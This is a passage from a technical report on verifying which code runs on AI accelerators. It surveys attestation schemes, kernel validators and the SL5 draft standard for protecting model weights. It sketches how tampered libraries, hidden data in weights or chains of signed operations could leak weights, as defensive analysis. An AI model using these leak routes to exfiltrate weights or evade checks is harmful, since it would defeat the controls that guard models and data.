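Another approach is to keep a record of code that loads after boot, so a verifier can inspect it later. Intel's confidential VMs have registers for this. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the boot process uses some of them, and tenants can add their own measurements to one called RTMR[3].

Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it, which means that the processor hashes the old value together with a new measurement and stores the result. If the company in the example had rented a machine with Intel processors instead of AMD ones, it could have used the register like this:

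1. Before loading the library, the loader hashes the file.
2. It extends the register with that hash and writes the library's name and hash in a log.
3. It loads the library.
4. At the next check, the company receives the log and a CPU report that contains the register's value. It repeats the calculation from the log and compares the results.

The report at 9:15 would now differ from the one at 9:05. The malicious library could delete its line from the log, but the log would then no longer match the register. The company would still have to recognise the hash as suspicious, and by then the weights might be gone.

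The record is complete only if the software that makes it records all the code that is loaded. Linux can measure ordinary files through its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which the developer in the NVIDIA forum thread suggests for checking the driver. A JIT-compiled GPU kernel may never exist as an ordinary file, so PyTorch or Triton would have to record it separately. Once malicious code is running, it might also load more code without recording it, although it could not remove the entry for its own file.

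AMD's reports offer a simpler option with weaker protection. The VM can write a list of what it has loaded, hash the list and place the hash in a 64-byte field that AMD's processor signs. The signature shows that the VM supplied this list, but a compromised VM could leave something out.

Companies have begun to build products around such records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using TEEs to verify the software that manages accelerators, aiming to document how a developer trained a model. These records come from the CPU side, whereas in some research prototypes the accelerator itself measures the program it receives.

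### Publishing the software behind a service

A customer learns little from a hash unless someone can examine the software it represents. Apple publishes much of the software for Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips and handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

Apple lists the service's software releases in a public transparency log. According to a passage from Apple reproduced on ComputerBase, a user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it. Apple therefore could not secretly use a special version to spy on one user.

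Apple deals with late-loading code mainly by forbidding it. Its servers refuse software without an authorised signature, and Apple states that the attestation includes all the code on a server. *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any way for staff to gain more access by loading additional software on a running server, even during a serious outage.

Apple says outside researchers can inspect the program files and run the software in a virtual environment on a Mac. It has also released the source code of some key components. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* names two of them: CloudAttestation, which creates and checks the servers' attestations, and Thimble, which helps a user's device verify them. Where Apple hasn't published a component's source code, researchers have to analyse the machine code.

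Apple (2026) also provides an audit report from Ernst & Young on its controls for setting up the servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026. Auditors can examine how employees work, which a hash cannot record.

A GPU rental company could not easily copy this arrangement. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so it can list every approved program in advance. A rental company could also publish its own software, but its tenants bring their own libraries and kernels, and many want to keep them secret.

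In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a way to handle secret code on a rented GPU. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in a confidential VM on Google Cloud. Outside organisations tested the model with private questions. Google did not see the questions, and the testers did not see the model's weights.

The method relies on reproducible builds from public source code for everything above the processor's closed firmware, so anyone can calculate the measurements the machine should report.

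Each party can hide part of its own code from the other, but the hidden part may call only functions on an approved list, such as PyTorch operations that do not use the network. Both parties must approve the code before it runs. The list restricts what the hidden code can do directly, but the approved functions and any GPU kernels they call must still be trustworthy.

### What a valid report does not prove

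Asad and colleagues explain in their primer on AMD's technology that a verifier can conclude from a valid CPU report that the report came from genuine AMD hardware with a particular firmware version, and that the VM started from a particular set of bytes. Even these conclusions assume that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key. Researchers have forged reports for some AMD processors by exploiting firmware flaws.

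The report does not show that those bytes are safe or correct. If someone adds a backdoor to an image before launch, the processor accurately measures the altered image. The measurement is "identity, not behavior", according to the primer, so the verifier needs some other reason to trust the software with that hash, such as a code review.

A valid report also does not show that the VM is still in the state it started in. An attacker could exploit a Linux bug an hour after launch without changing the launch hash. Trask and colleagues note that if the VM accepts SSH logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the other party has checked the signed hash. Their design therefore requires an operating system with SSH disabled.

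Closed software adds another problem, because attestation can prove that a specific program is running but not that it does what its vendor claims. A tenant could use dm-verity to make sure that a VM loads the exact version of cuBLAS that NVIDIA released, but would still have to trust NVIDIA's account of what the library does with the matrices or analyse the machine code itself.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND recommendation that, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, developers specify the code inside the TEE in advance, audit it to make sure it does not leak the weights, and sign it. Attestation can help confirm that the code that started is the code that was audited, but it does not replace the audit.

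## Prototypes that attest the accelerator program itself

An NVIDIA attestation report identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the kernels that a tenant runs. In 2023 and 2024, three research teams published prototypes that also check the accelerator's program. Microsoft and the chip maker Graphcore compiled a whole job into one binary that the accelerator could check. Huawei's team had the accelerator check a list of operations just before running them. Researchers in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia used timing to check the program on an ordinary NVIDIA GPU without attestation hardware.

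### A whole job in one binary

Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) is unusually easy to attest because its compiler plans almost everything in advance. The GC200 model has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, totalling about 900 MB. The compiler assigns each calculation to a core and schedules when the cores exchange data and read from the host's memory. The binary therefore fixes the program's entire control flow and data flow. On a GPU, software on the CPU chooses which kernels to launch as the program runs, so the hash of one kernel reveals little about the whole computation.

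Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a set of security circuits that take up less than 1% of the chip. They assume an attacker controls the host's operating system and has physical access to the machine, but they trust the IPU itself, the machine-learning framework, the compiler and a separate security chip on the IPU's board. Unlike NVIDIA's design, ITX does not need a TEE on the CPU.

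Suppose a software company wants to train a model on a hospital's scans using a rented IPU:

1. The company compiles the training program on its own computers. The compiler also writes a manifest that contains the binary's hash and a schedule for loading encryption keys.
2. The company encrypts the binary, and the hospital encrypts its scans. Both upload their files to the cloud provider but keep the keys.
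3. The security chip puts the IPU into a trusted mode, which blocks the host from the IPU's memory and settings. It then erases the memory.
4. The security chip signs a report that covers the IPU's settings, the manifest, the parties' certificates and the small loader program that will fetch the binary.
5. The company and the hospital check the report. If they accept it, they send their keys in a form that only the security chip can read.
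6. The loader fetches the binary in blocks of 1 KB. The IPU decrypts the blocks and rejects any that the host has altered or reordered. The loader then hashes the decrypted program, and the security chip compares the result with the manifest.
7. The IPU trains the model and encrypts it for the agreed recipients.

The hospital still needs to know what the hash in the manifest represents. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that all parties review the training script, compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same manifest and binary. This reproducible build connects the attested hash to source code that the hospital has read. But the company has to show the hospital its training script, which it may not want to do.

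Graphcore's security chip generates its own secret the first time it starts, so the manufacturer never has a copy. NVIDIA's GPUs instead receive their secret key at the factory.

### What the ITX board did and did not do

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX by training three sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of tiny pictures. They compared one IPU with a confidential VM on a 48-core AMD server:

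| Model | IPU without ITX (images per second) | IPU with ITX | Extra time with ITX | AMD confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (smallest) | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% | 1,276 |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% | 446 |
| ResNet-110 (largest) | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% | 212 |

Only the largest model had an overhead below 5%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Setting up and closing the TEE accounted for about 96% of the overhead and encryption during the job for 4%, so longer jobs lose proportionally less time. Vaswani and colleagues expect the overhead to be negligible for models that train for days or weeks. That seems plausible, though their longest protected IPU run took only 19 minutes.

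With protection on, the IPU was 13 to 17 times faster than the AMD server. Most of this gap comes from comparing an AI chip with a CPU, since the IPU was also 12 to 20 times faster with protection off on both machines. The IPU was an engineering sample running at 900 MHz out of a possible 1,400 MHz, according to the conference slides by Vaswani and colleagues.

The prototype also left out the most important step for provenance. Its loader did not hash the decrypted program, so the security chip could not compare the program with the manifest. Encryption still kept the cloud provider from changing the binary, because the provider did not have the key. But the software company had the key, so it could probably have shown the hospital one manifest and then supplied a different binary without the prototype detecting it.

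The development board had physical weaknesses too. The security chip was separate from the IPU, so someone with access to the board could intercept the keys travelling between them. The links between IPUs were also unencrypted. These weaknesses matter because the cloud provider houses the board and is one of the parties ITX is meant to guard against. Vaswani and colleagues say that building the security chip into later IPUs and encrypting the links could fix both problems.

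### Huawei's check on a list of tasks

Most PyTorch users do not compile an entire job in a secure environment before running it. Huawei researchers designed Ascend-CC in 2024 to protect ordinary PyTorch programs on the company's Ascend neural processing units (NPUs). Dhar, Thorens and colleagues present a later version under a new name in *GUARDAIN*.

The design assumes that the model's owner, the data's owner and the cloud provider distrust one another. The only thing all three trust is the NPU, including its firmware and built-in security module. The host's operating system, driver and copy of PyTorch may be hostile.

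The difficulty is that this untrusted host gives the NPU its instructions. When a tenant multiplies two matrices, software on the host turns the request into three tasks:

1. Copy the two matrices to the NPU.
2. Multiply them.
3. Copy the result back to the host.

The multiplication task gives the NPU the addresses of the operator binary, the input data and some working space. In Dhar and colleagues' example, the binary starts at address `0x20`. A hostile host could replace the binary, change the address or add a fourth task that copies the model's weights to the host. Encrypting the weights on their way to the NPU would not prevent this, because the NPU has to decrypt them before using them.

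Huawei's answer is task attestation, in which the NPU checks the planned computation before it starts. In simplified form, call the code for the three tasks B1, B2 and B3. (A real copy task may be a command to the NPU's copying hardware instead of a compiled binary.) The check uses two short authentication codes, which an attacker cannot forge without a secret key:

`content code = code(B1, B2, B3)`

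`address code = code(address of B1, address of B2, address of B3)`

After the host has loaded everything, the NPU removes the relevant memory from the host's address map so that the host can no longer read or change it. The NPU then calculates both codes from what is in its memory and compares them with the expected values. If either differs, it aborts the job. Otherwise it runs the tasks, encrypts the result and only then gives the host access to the memory again.

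| What the host does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes an instruction in B2 | The content code differs, so the NPU aborts |
| Points the multiplication task at other code | The address code differs, so the NPU aborts |
| Adds a task that copies out the weights | The task list no longer matches the codes, so the NPU aborts |
| Tries to replace B2 after the check | The memory is locked, so the attempt fails |
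| Refuses to run the job | The design does not prevent this |

Locking the memory before the check closes the gap between checking and loading that Red Hat's signed cache for Triton leaves open.

Dhar and colleagues built the prototype by changing the firmware of an Ascend 910A, without new hardware. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the inference overhead was 0.91% for GPT-neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters, and 0.028% for Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, which has 8 billion. The larger model does much more computation per input, so any fixed overhead is probably a smaller share of its running time. In training, the overhead was 0.16% for a small language model and less than 0.001% for an image-recognition network.

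These figures are not directly comparable with ITX's 3%, which looks far worse but includes the overhead of setting up and closing the TEE. Dhar and colleagues describe their set-up as a separate one-time overhead.

They also emphasise that programmers can use PyTorch without changing it, but their comparison of designs lists required changes to the underlying driver, runtime and operators.

### SAGE and the stopwatch

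If a tenant asks a program on an untrusted GPU to hash its own code, an altered program can return the hash of the original. Hardware attestation solves this with a secret key that the program cannot access. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) tried to solve it without a key by making a false answer take longer than a true one.

They used NVIDIA's A100, which belongs to the generation before NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation. Their attacker has administrator rights on the host and can run malicious code on the GPU. The verifier runs on the same machine inside an SGX enclave, Intel's TEE for individual programs:

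1. The verifier sends the GPU a checking program and a set of random numbers, then starts a timer.
2. The checking program reads its own code in an unpredictable order that depends on the random numbers and combines what it reads into a checksum.
3. The verifier stops the timer when the checksum arrives and recalculates the checksum on the CPU.
4. If the answer is correct and arrived in time, the verifier and the GPU agree on an encryption key. The checking program then verifies the hash of the tenant's kernel and launches it.

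If an attacker changes the checking program to launch a different kernel, the altered program must detect reads of the changed code and substitute the original values to produce the right checksum. This adds at least one instruction to a loop that runs 100,000 times. The attacker cannot easily move the extra work to idle parts of the chip, because the checking program occupies all 108 of the A100's processor groups and all their registers.

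The method works only if nobody can write a faster version of the loop, since an attacker could use the saved time to cheat. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's machine instructions, so the team worked out their format from compiled samples and wrote the loop directly in machine code. This version ran about 230% faster than the one NVIDIA's tools produced.

In the main test, an honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the team set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. About 0.5% of honest runs would also exceed the limit and have to start again.

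The tested version of SAGE lacked one of its own defences, code that modifies itself as it runs, which ties the checksum to the instructions that the GPU actually executes. Without it, an attacker can keep an untouched copy of the checking program in memory, calculate the checksum from that copy and run an altered version elsewhere. Adding this defence reduced the GPU's utilisation from 99% to 75% because the chip kept waiting for new instructions, and an attacker can hide extra work in that idle time.

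The team found a way to restore full utilisation, but the verifier then needed 497 seconds on an AMD machine and 2,337 seconds (39 minutes) on an Intel one to recalculate the checksum, which they considered too slow to be practical. No version they tested combined speed, sensitivity to a single added instruction and protection against the copying attack. They think GPU makers could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the instruction cache.

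### What SAGE has to assume

The time limit depends on the hardware. If the tenant expects an A100 and the provider has installed a faster GPU, that GPU might compute a forged checksum within the limit. SAGE therefore assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model, its number of cores and its clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic when the user manages the hardware or trusts the cloud provider to describe it. They also trust the GPU's firmware and Intel's SGX.

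An attacker could also forward the challenge to another GPU. If that GPU is in the same machine, SAGE checks the GPUs from most to least powerful, so that no unchecked GPU is faster than the one under test. If it is in a different machine, the network delay should reveal the forwarding, provided the time limit is strict enough.

SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time of kernels that take longer than 14.24 milliseconds, not counting encryption. Many AI kernels are much shorter. In Asad and Grunseid's simulated text generation, kernels averaged roughly 14 microseconds. SAGE would probably slow such a program considerably unless developers combined many operations into one kernel. Ivanov and colleagues leave support for libraries such as TensorFlow, which divide their work between the CPU and GPU, to future work.

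SAGE is intended partly as a backup for hardware attestation. If a tenant uses both, an attacker who has extracted a GPU's secret key would still have to pass SAGE's timing check.

### Timing that identifies the chip

Newer research uses timing to identify the GPU instead of the program running on it. This addresses part of SAGE's hardware assumption, because a tenant could check whether the provider has installed the promised GPU model.

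In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long each of a GPU's processor groups takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern depends on the chip's physical layout, and a tenant can measure it without special privileges. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the typical measurement varied by only 0.09 clock cycles.

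The method also distinguishes types of hardware. NVIDIA's B200 consists of two connected chips, and crossing from one to the other took 30 extra cycles. The older V100 showed no such division. A provider that charges for a B200 but supplies a V100 would therefore have trouble hiding the substitution.

Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in telling two physical GPUs apart, but the two were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of processor groups. The test does not show that the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s, and they rely on earlier research for that.

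Network delays also provided an estimate of the B200's location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the machine is near the sender of the request. Measurements from 168 places put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.

The certificate contains hashes of the probe and its measurements, which can expose later changes to either. A provider that controls the host could perhaps interfere with the measurements before the tenant hashes them. Neither the measurements nor the certificate identifies the tenant's kernels or their author, and Alpay and Alpay state that they do not prove the firmware's integrity either.

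### The right kernel in the wrong place

SAGE checks a kernel when it loads. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, argues that this leaves two gaps.

An attacker might replace one approved kernel with another. WarpGuard gives the example of a robot whose software includes several genuine models, where the attacker substitutes one that usually reports no obstacle. A plain allow-list would accept the substitution. WarpGuard therefore hashes each kernel at launch and checks it against a policy for that point in the CPU program. The policy also fixes the number of threads, because changing it can alter the result.

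The other gap is that an attacker may be able to exploit a bug in an approved kernel after launch, making it run its existing instructions in a different sequence without changing its hash. WarpGuard records the path that each group of 32 threads takes through the kernel and compares it with the paths the program allows.

The kernel hash covers the position and operation code of each instruction. If it omits operands, such as constants and memory addresses, an attacker might be able to change them without changing the hash.

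WarpGuard's reported overheads were moderate in tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the driver and CUDA, so it would not protect a tenant from a cloud provider that controls them. It also does not cover code that a program generates while running.

### JIT compilation, interactive use and sharing

The designs differ in how well they would suit a typical cloud tenant:

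| | ITX | Ascend-CC | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIT-compiled kernels | No place for them in the tested offline mode | Need an expected code before they run | Need a trusted compiler to supply the kernel |
| Interactive use | Tested only on training | Tested on chat and code completion | Tested on a small neural network |
| Sharing a chip at the same time | No | No | No |
| Main parties the tenant trusts | Graphcore, plus the authors of the framework and compiler | Huawei | NVIDIA, Intel and whoever describes the hardware |

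All of these prototypes have difficulty with JIT compilation, because if the untrusted host compiles the kernel, the tenant has no reliable hash or code to compare the result with.

One solution is to put the compiler inside a TEE. Vaswani and colleagues describe a version of ITX in which TensorFlow and the IPU compiler run in an SGX enclave on the CPU. The enclave compiles the program, encrypts it with fresh keys and sends it to the IPU. This is more flexible, but the tenant then has to trust the CPU and all the software in the enclave. The same approach could probably work for SAGE, which already has an enclave, if the compiler produced the final machine code there. NVIDIA's driver normally does that step outside the enclave.

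Ascend NPUs can receive tasks all at once or one at a time as they become ready. Checking a complete list of tasks fits the first method more naturally, because a tenant who writes code interactively, with each step depending on the last result, may not know all the tasks when the job starts.

ITX could also serve a finished model to customers. Vaswani and colleagues propose giving each customer a separate key on the IPU when there are only a few. A larger service would need a trusted server in front of the IPU to decrypt requests and re-encrypt them with a smaller set of keys.

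All three designs give one tenant the whole accelerator. They could work in a cloud that rents each device to one customer at a time, but not in one that shares a device among tenants through time-slicing or partitioning. For ITX this is partly a security feature, since no other tenant can spy on the job through shared hardware. SAGE also requires the tenant's own kernels to fill the GPU, because an attacker could use any capacity they leave free.

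Dhar and colleagues call single tenancy a limitation, but argue that large language models leave little room for sharing. Their figures support this for big models. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters needs 147 GB at 16-bit precision, more than any accelerator in their comparison has. The 8-billion-parameter version needs about 17 GB, roughly half the memory of an Ascend 910A, so providers that serve smaller models might still want to share accelerators.

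### What commercial products have adopted

The main commercial design pairs a confidential VM with an attested GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls NVIDIA's version the most mature TEE platform aimed at AI. Like ITX, NVIDIA's version isolates the accelerator and encrypts traffic from the host, but it leaves the tenant to control which kernels run.

The GPU does not need a list of approved kernels, which probably helped adoption because tenants can keep their existing GPU software, including JIT compilers.

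Apple's Private Cloud Compute is closer to the prototypes because Apple states that its attestation covers all the code on a server. However, it has no tenants who supply their own kernels.

Huawei documents remote attestation for confidential VMs on its Kunpeng 950 CPU, but this is not evidence that the company has added task attestation to its Ascend products. Dhar and colleagues compared their design with 13 others, including those from NVIDIA and Apple, and credited only their own with attesting a full list of tasks. They did not credit ITX, even though its manifest is meant to cover the whole program in a single hash.

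### A valid report for a malicious kernel

Suppose the software company in the ITX example trains its model with a library whose matrix multiplication an attacker has tampered with before release.

The company's binary includes the malicious multiplication, and the manifest contains the hash of that binary. If the hospital compiles the same script with the same library, it gets the same hash. Both parties find what they expect in the report and release their keys. Even a complete version of ITX would accept the program, because the IPU is running exactly the binary both parties approved.

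ITX would still limit the damage. The IPU encrypts the model and sends it only to the agreed recipients, so the malicious code could not send the scans directly to an outside server. But the code could corrupt the model, or hide parts of the scans in the model's weights, so that the company would receive patient data without anyone breaking the encryption.

Task attestation on an Ascend NPU has the same limitation. If the model's owner approves a malicious operator binary, the expected codes match that binary, so the comparison succeeds. Someone could also leak data through a chain of individually harmless operations, and detecting this requires analysing what the program does. In SAGE, the tenant supplies the kernel, and the GPU confirms only that it has received and launched that kernel unchanged.

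The designs also provide little information about who wrote the code. ITX's report includes certificates for the company and the hospital, but not for the developers of the libraries that the company compiled into its program. A signature from a library's developer would identify them, but it would also be valid for the malicious version.

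## Checking what the code does as well as who signed it

A malicious or compromised vendor can sign harmful code, so someone also has to check what the code does, either by analysing it before it runs or monitoring it while it runs.

Analysis before execution can cover every input the code might receive, including the unusual matrix width that triggers the leak in the earlier example. However, it works only for properties that someone can state precisely, such as "this kernel never writes outside this range of addresses", and it is sometimes inconclusive. Monitoring can resolve some of these inconclusive cases because it checks the values that occur when the code runs. But it can't check inputs that have not arrived yet, and the data may already have leaked by the time it raises an alarm.

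Monitors can also miss errors that occur while they are running. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran small programs with deliberate memory errors under memcheck, a widely used NVIDIA tool for catching such errors at run time. Memcheck detected 18 of the 144 errors. On a GPU, an overflow can run directly from one valid block of memory into another, so the address it reaches may look legitimate.

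### How Honeycomb checks a GPU binary

FPGA clouds check circuit designs before loading them. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable check for GPUs, which lets applications whose owners don't trust one another share a chip. The check analyses the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the vendor's description of the file.

Honeycomb divides the GPU addresses that each application can use into regions. A kernel may write only to its own application's private region. It can read its code and arguments but not change them, and one region is completely off limits. When an application loads a kernel, a program called the validator does the following:

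1. It decodes the instructions and works out how control and data move through the kernel.
2. It confirms that the kernel never reads a register before setting it.
3. For each instruction that accesses memory, it writes the address as a formula in terms of the thread's number and the kernel's arguments.
4. It calculates the range of addresses that the formula can produce and checks that the kernel may access that whole range.
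5. It confirms that every jump leads to a valid place in the kernel. It does not accept jumps to calculated addresses or code that modifies itself.

Step 4 needs some facts about the arguments, such as where an array starts. The developer supplies these as preconditions. At every launch, a small monitor inside the application's confidential VM checks them against the real arguments and runs the kernel only if they hold. A second monitor, underneath the GPU driver, stops the driver from giving one application access to another's private memory, so tenants do not have to trust the driver.

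### One access it can prove and one it cannot

Mai and colleagues give the example of a kernel that fills an array with the value `b`. Each thread calculates its own number and writes one four-byte element:

`tid = block number × 256 + thread number within the block`

`base[tid] = b`

The preconditions are that block numbers run from 0 to 127, thread numbers run from 0 to 255, and the array's starting address, `base`, is at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the private region.

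The highest possible `tid` is 127 × 256 + 255 = 32,767. At four bytes per element, that thread writes to `base` + 131,068, which is at least 8 bytes below the top of the region, so its four bytes fit. The lowest address any thread writes to is `base`, and the private region starts at address zero, so no thread can write below the region. The validator has proved that this instruction is safe for every thread and every value of `b`, and the kernel can run without any extra instructions.

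Now suppose that another kernel contains this line:

`a[b[i]] = v`

Here the position in `a` depends on `b[i]`, a number stored in memory. The validator does not track what the memory contains, so it cannot tell how large that number is. The developer has to add a runtime check before the write, for example that `b[i]` is below 32,768. If `a` meets the same precondition as `base`, the write then stays inside the region. Without the check, the validator rejects the kernel.

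Many legitimate programs need accesses of this kind, for example to sort numbers or to multiply matrices that are mostly zeros, so a rejection is not evidence of malice. But a malicious vendor gains nothing by disguising an address with complicated arithmetic, because the validator rejects any access it cannot prove safe.

### Results on 149 kernels

Mai and colleagues adapted 149 kernels from 23 applications to pass the validator. The applications included the image classifier ResNet18, the language model BERT, a program that trains a small GPT model and 19 scientific benchmarks. The kernels contain about 11,300 instructions that access memory, but the team added only 107 runtime checks. Of these, 44 were in the GPT training program, which sorts data during training, and none were in ResNet18 or BERT.

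Matrix multiplication was easy to validate because fast multiplication kernels read memory in regular patterns. The largest kernel tested, an 11,297-instruction multiplication kernel from AMD's rocBLAS library, needed no runtime checks.

Some kernels needed other changes. In one benchmark, the compiler had turned `-1-bx` into a single instruction that the validator could not interpret, so the team rewrote the expression. The results are therefore for adapted kernels, and a provider running the validator on unmodified vendor files would probably see more rejections. Adding a check also invalidates the vendor's signature.

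The cost in speed varied:

- BERT ran 2% slower, and GPT training showed no slowdown.
- Across all the applications, the results ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Honeycomb uses its own simpler driver, which sped up some programs and slowed down others.
- Runtime checks slowed one benchmark by 19%. Most of this came from a single check inside a nested loop, and moving it to the outer loop removed the cost.

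Validation took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel, and 162 milliseconds for the whole GPT training program. That is fast enough to consider for JIT-compiled kernels, and the validator needs only the finished machine code and its preconditions, not a hash prepared in advance. Some of the kernels tested came from PyTorch's own code generation. But if a newly compiled kernel needed a manual runtime check, the job would have to stop until someone added the check.

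Honeycomb's prototype ran on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card, and the team had not yet enabled hardware protection for the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver. Honeycomb does not address side channels, such as inferring another user's data from timing, or attacks that keep the GPU busy.

### Rewriting kernels to confine them

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) adds protective instructions to every kernel instead of relying on a proof. It is designed for NVIDIA GPUs that run several tenants' kernels at once. It extracts the PTX from a program and its libraries, adds two instructions before each load and store, and compiles the result. This works even for closed libraries such as cuBLAS, because they include PTX. In PyTorch alone, Guardian found about 28,000 kernels with nearly 3 million loads and stores.

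Each tenant gets one continuous block of memory whose size is a power of two. Suppose a tenant's 16 MB block starts at address `0x7fa2d0000000`, and a kernel tries to read a neighbour's data at `0x7fa2c1234567`:

1. The first added instruction keeps only the last six hexadecimal digits, `234567`. These are enough to identify any position within 16 MB.
2. The second puts the start of the tenant's own block in front, which gives `0x7fa2d0234567`.

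The kernel therefore reads its own tenant's memory instead. Guardian does not report the attempt, so a buggy program may corrupt its own data without warning, and the provider does not learn that a tenant tried to read another tenant's data. Guardian can instead detect violations by checking each address, but this takes about 80 clock cycles per access, compared with 8 for the two instructions.

With the faster method, Caffe and PyTorch programs ran 4% to 12% slower than they ordinarily do on NVIDIA's software, and 9% slower on average. Guardian leaves some less common types of GPU memory unprotected, including unified memory. It also changes every kernel, so a provider would have to verify the vendor's signature before Guardian rewrites the code, and then trust Guardian to produce the version that runs.

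A provider could also restrict the language in which people write GPU code. *gpu_ext* (2025) does this for small policies that run inside the GPU driver and on the GPU. These policies are written in eBPF, a limited instruction set that Linux uses for small programs inside its kernel, and a verifier checks them before they run. The design allows for mistakes in the policies but relies on trustworthy administrators to load them, so it does not address a malicious insider.

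Other defences guard against attackers who exploit bugs in benign kernels. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that NVIDIA GPUs can execute instructions from memory meant for data, so malicious input to a vulnerable kernel can introduce new code after all signature checks are complete. Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes another system called WarpGuard, unrelated to theirs, that checks certain jumps and function returns just before the GPU follows them. It assumes that the vendor's program is vulnerable but not malicious, and it leaves jumps unprotected when their legitimate destinations cannot be determined from the machine code.

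### Proving that a kernel is correct

Confinement limits where a kernel can write, but the kernel can still write wrong numbers to the locations it is allowed to use. Two systems from November 2026 are designed to prove more about what a kernel does.

*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help prove that a kernel has no memory errors or conflicts between threads. The model annotates the source code with statements about which memory each thread may use. KernelArmor confirms that the model changed nothing else, and a conventional verification program then checks the proof. A mistaken annotation usually makes the proof fail. However, the model also proposes the conditions under which the kernel has to be safe, so people still need to check that those conditions are reasonable.

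KernelArmor was tested on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels, most of them from a collection of AI-generated code. It proved 84 safe (11.4%), reported potential bugs in 582 (78.6%) and gave no conclusive result for the rest. More than half of the potential bugs were integer overflows. One overflow occurred only when a kernel multiplied 65,536 by 32,768, which gives a number just too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Ordinary tests rarely use such sizes. A malicious author could plant a bug like this and later claim it was a mistake.

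KernelArmor also helped an AI agent write safer kernels. In each of 77 runs, the agent tried to speed up a PyTorch operation, and a new version could become the current best only after KernelArmor verified it. Every run ended with a verified kernel, and these kernels were on average only 1% slower than those the agent wrote without the requirement, of which only 12 of 77 were provably safe. The median check took 12 minutes, which is acceptable during development but far too slow for JIT compilation. KernelArmor also needs the source code and assumes that external libraries such as cuBLAS work correctly, so it cannot examine a closed vendor library.

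*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a kernel computes the right answer by comparing its PTX with a simple reference program and trying to prove that both give the same output, whatever order the GPU's threads run in. It verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers, and flagged 64 for possible problems. Successful proofs took a median of 14.9 seconds. The work led to fixes in several widely used projects, including vLLM and NVIDIA's CUTLASS library.

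Each SentryWard proof applies to fixed matrix sizes. A kernel that gives wrong answers only at one unusual width would pass at every other width, so a tenant would have to verify every size it plans to use and refuse the rest. SentryWard also treats numbers as exact, although GPUs round them, so it can miss errors caused by rounding.

### Signed code only: the SL5 draft standard

AI companies worry about the theft of their most capable models' weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of rules for protecting those weights. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, data centres and government. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach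 this level by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Accelerators there would verify a signature on all code before running it. The rule explicitly covers operator binaries, so a signed container or signed firmware would not be enough.

Companies would have to test and sign all code before it enters an enclave, and nobody could write code interactively inside one. This would presumably rule out ordinary JIT compilation, unless the company compiled and signed the kernels elsewhere first. AI systems that write and run their own research experiments would work in confined environments outside the enclaves.

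As well as signatures, the draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would slow down even a leak through validly signed code. At a hypothetical limit of 10 kilobytes per second, copying out the 147 GB mentioned earlier for Llama 3's largest version would take about 170 days.

Thiergart and colleagues find several gaps in current chips:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU. The draft wants the accelerator to control both itself, so that they hold even if an attacker takes over the host.
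- Chip makers' security designs exclude physical attacks.
- Current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining approved operations to extract data.

New hardware security features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to involve chip makers while they are still designing future accelerators. One of its open questions is whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### Approved operations that leak data together

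Suppose an accelerator holds a secret matrix of weights, `W`, and accepts two signed operations. One multiplies an input by `W`, and the other sends a result to a user. A company needs both operations to serve its model.

An attacker who controls the host sends the identity matrix as the input, so multiplying it by `W` gives `W`. The attacker then tells the accelerator to send out the result. Both operations are validly signed and work as intended, but running them in sequence leaks the weights.

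Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two ways to prevent it. The first is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Huawei's Ascend-CC prototype. For a language model, the approved sequence would run every layer before sending anything out, so the attacker could not export the result of the first multiplication.

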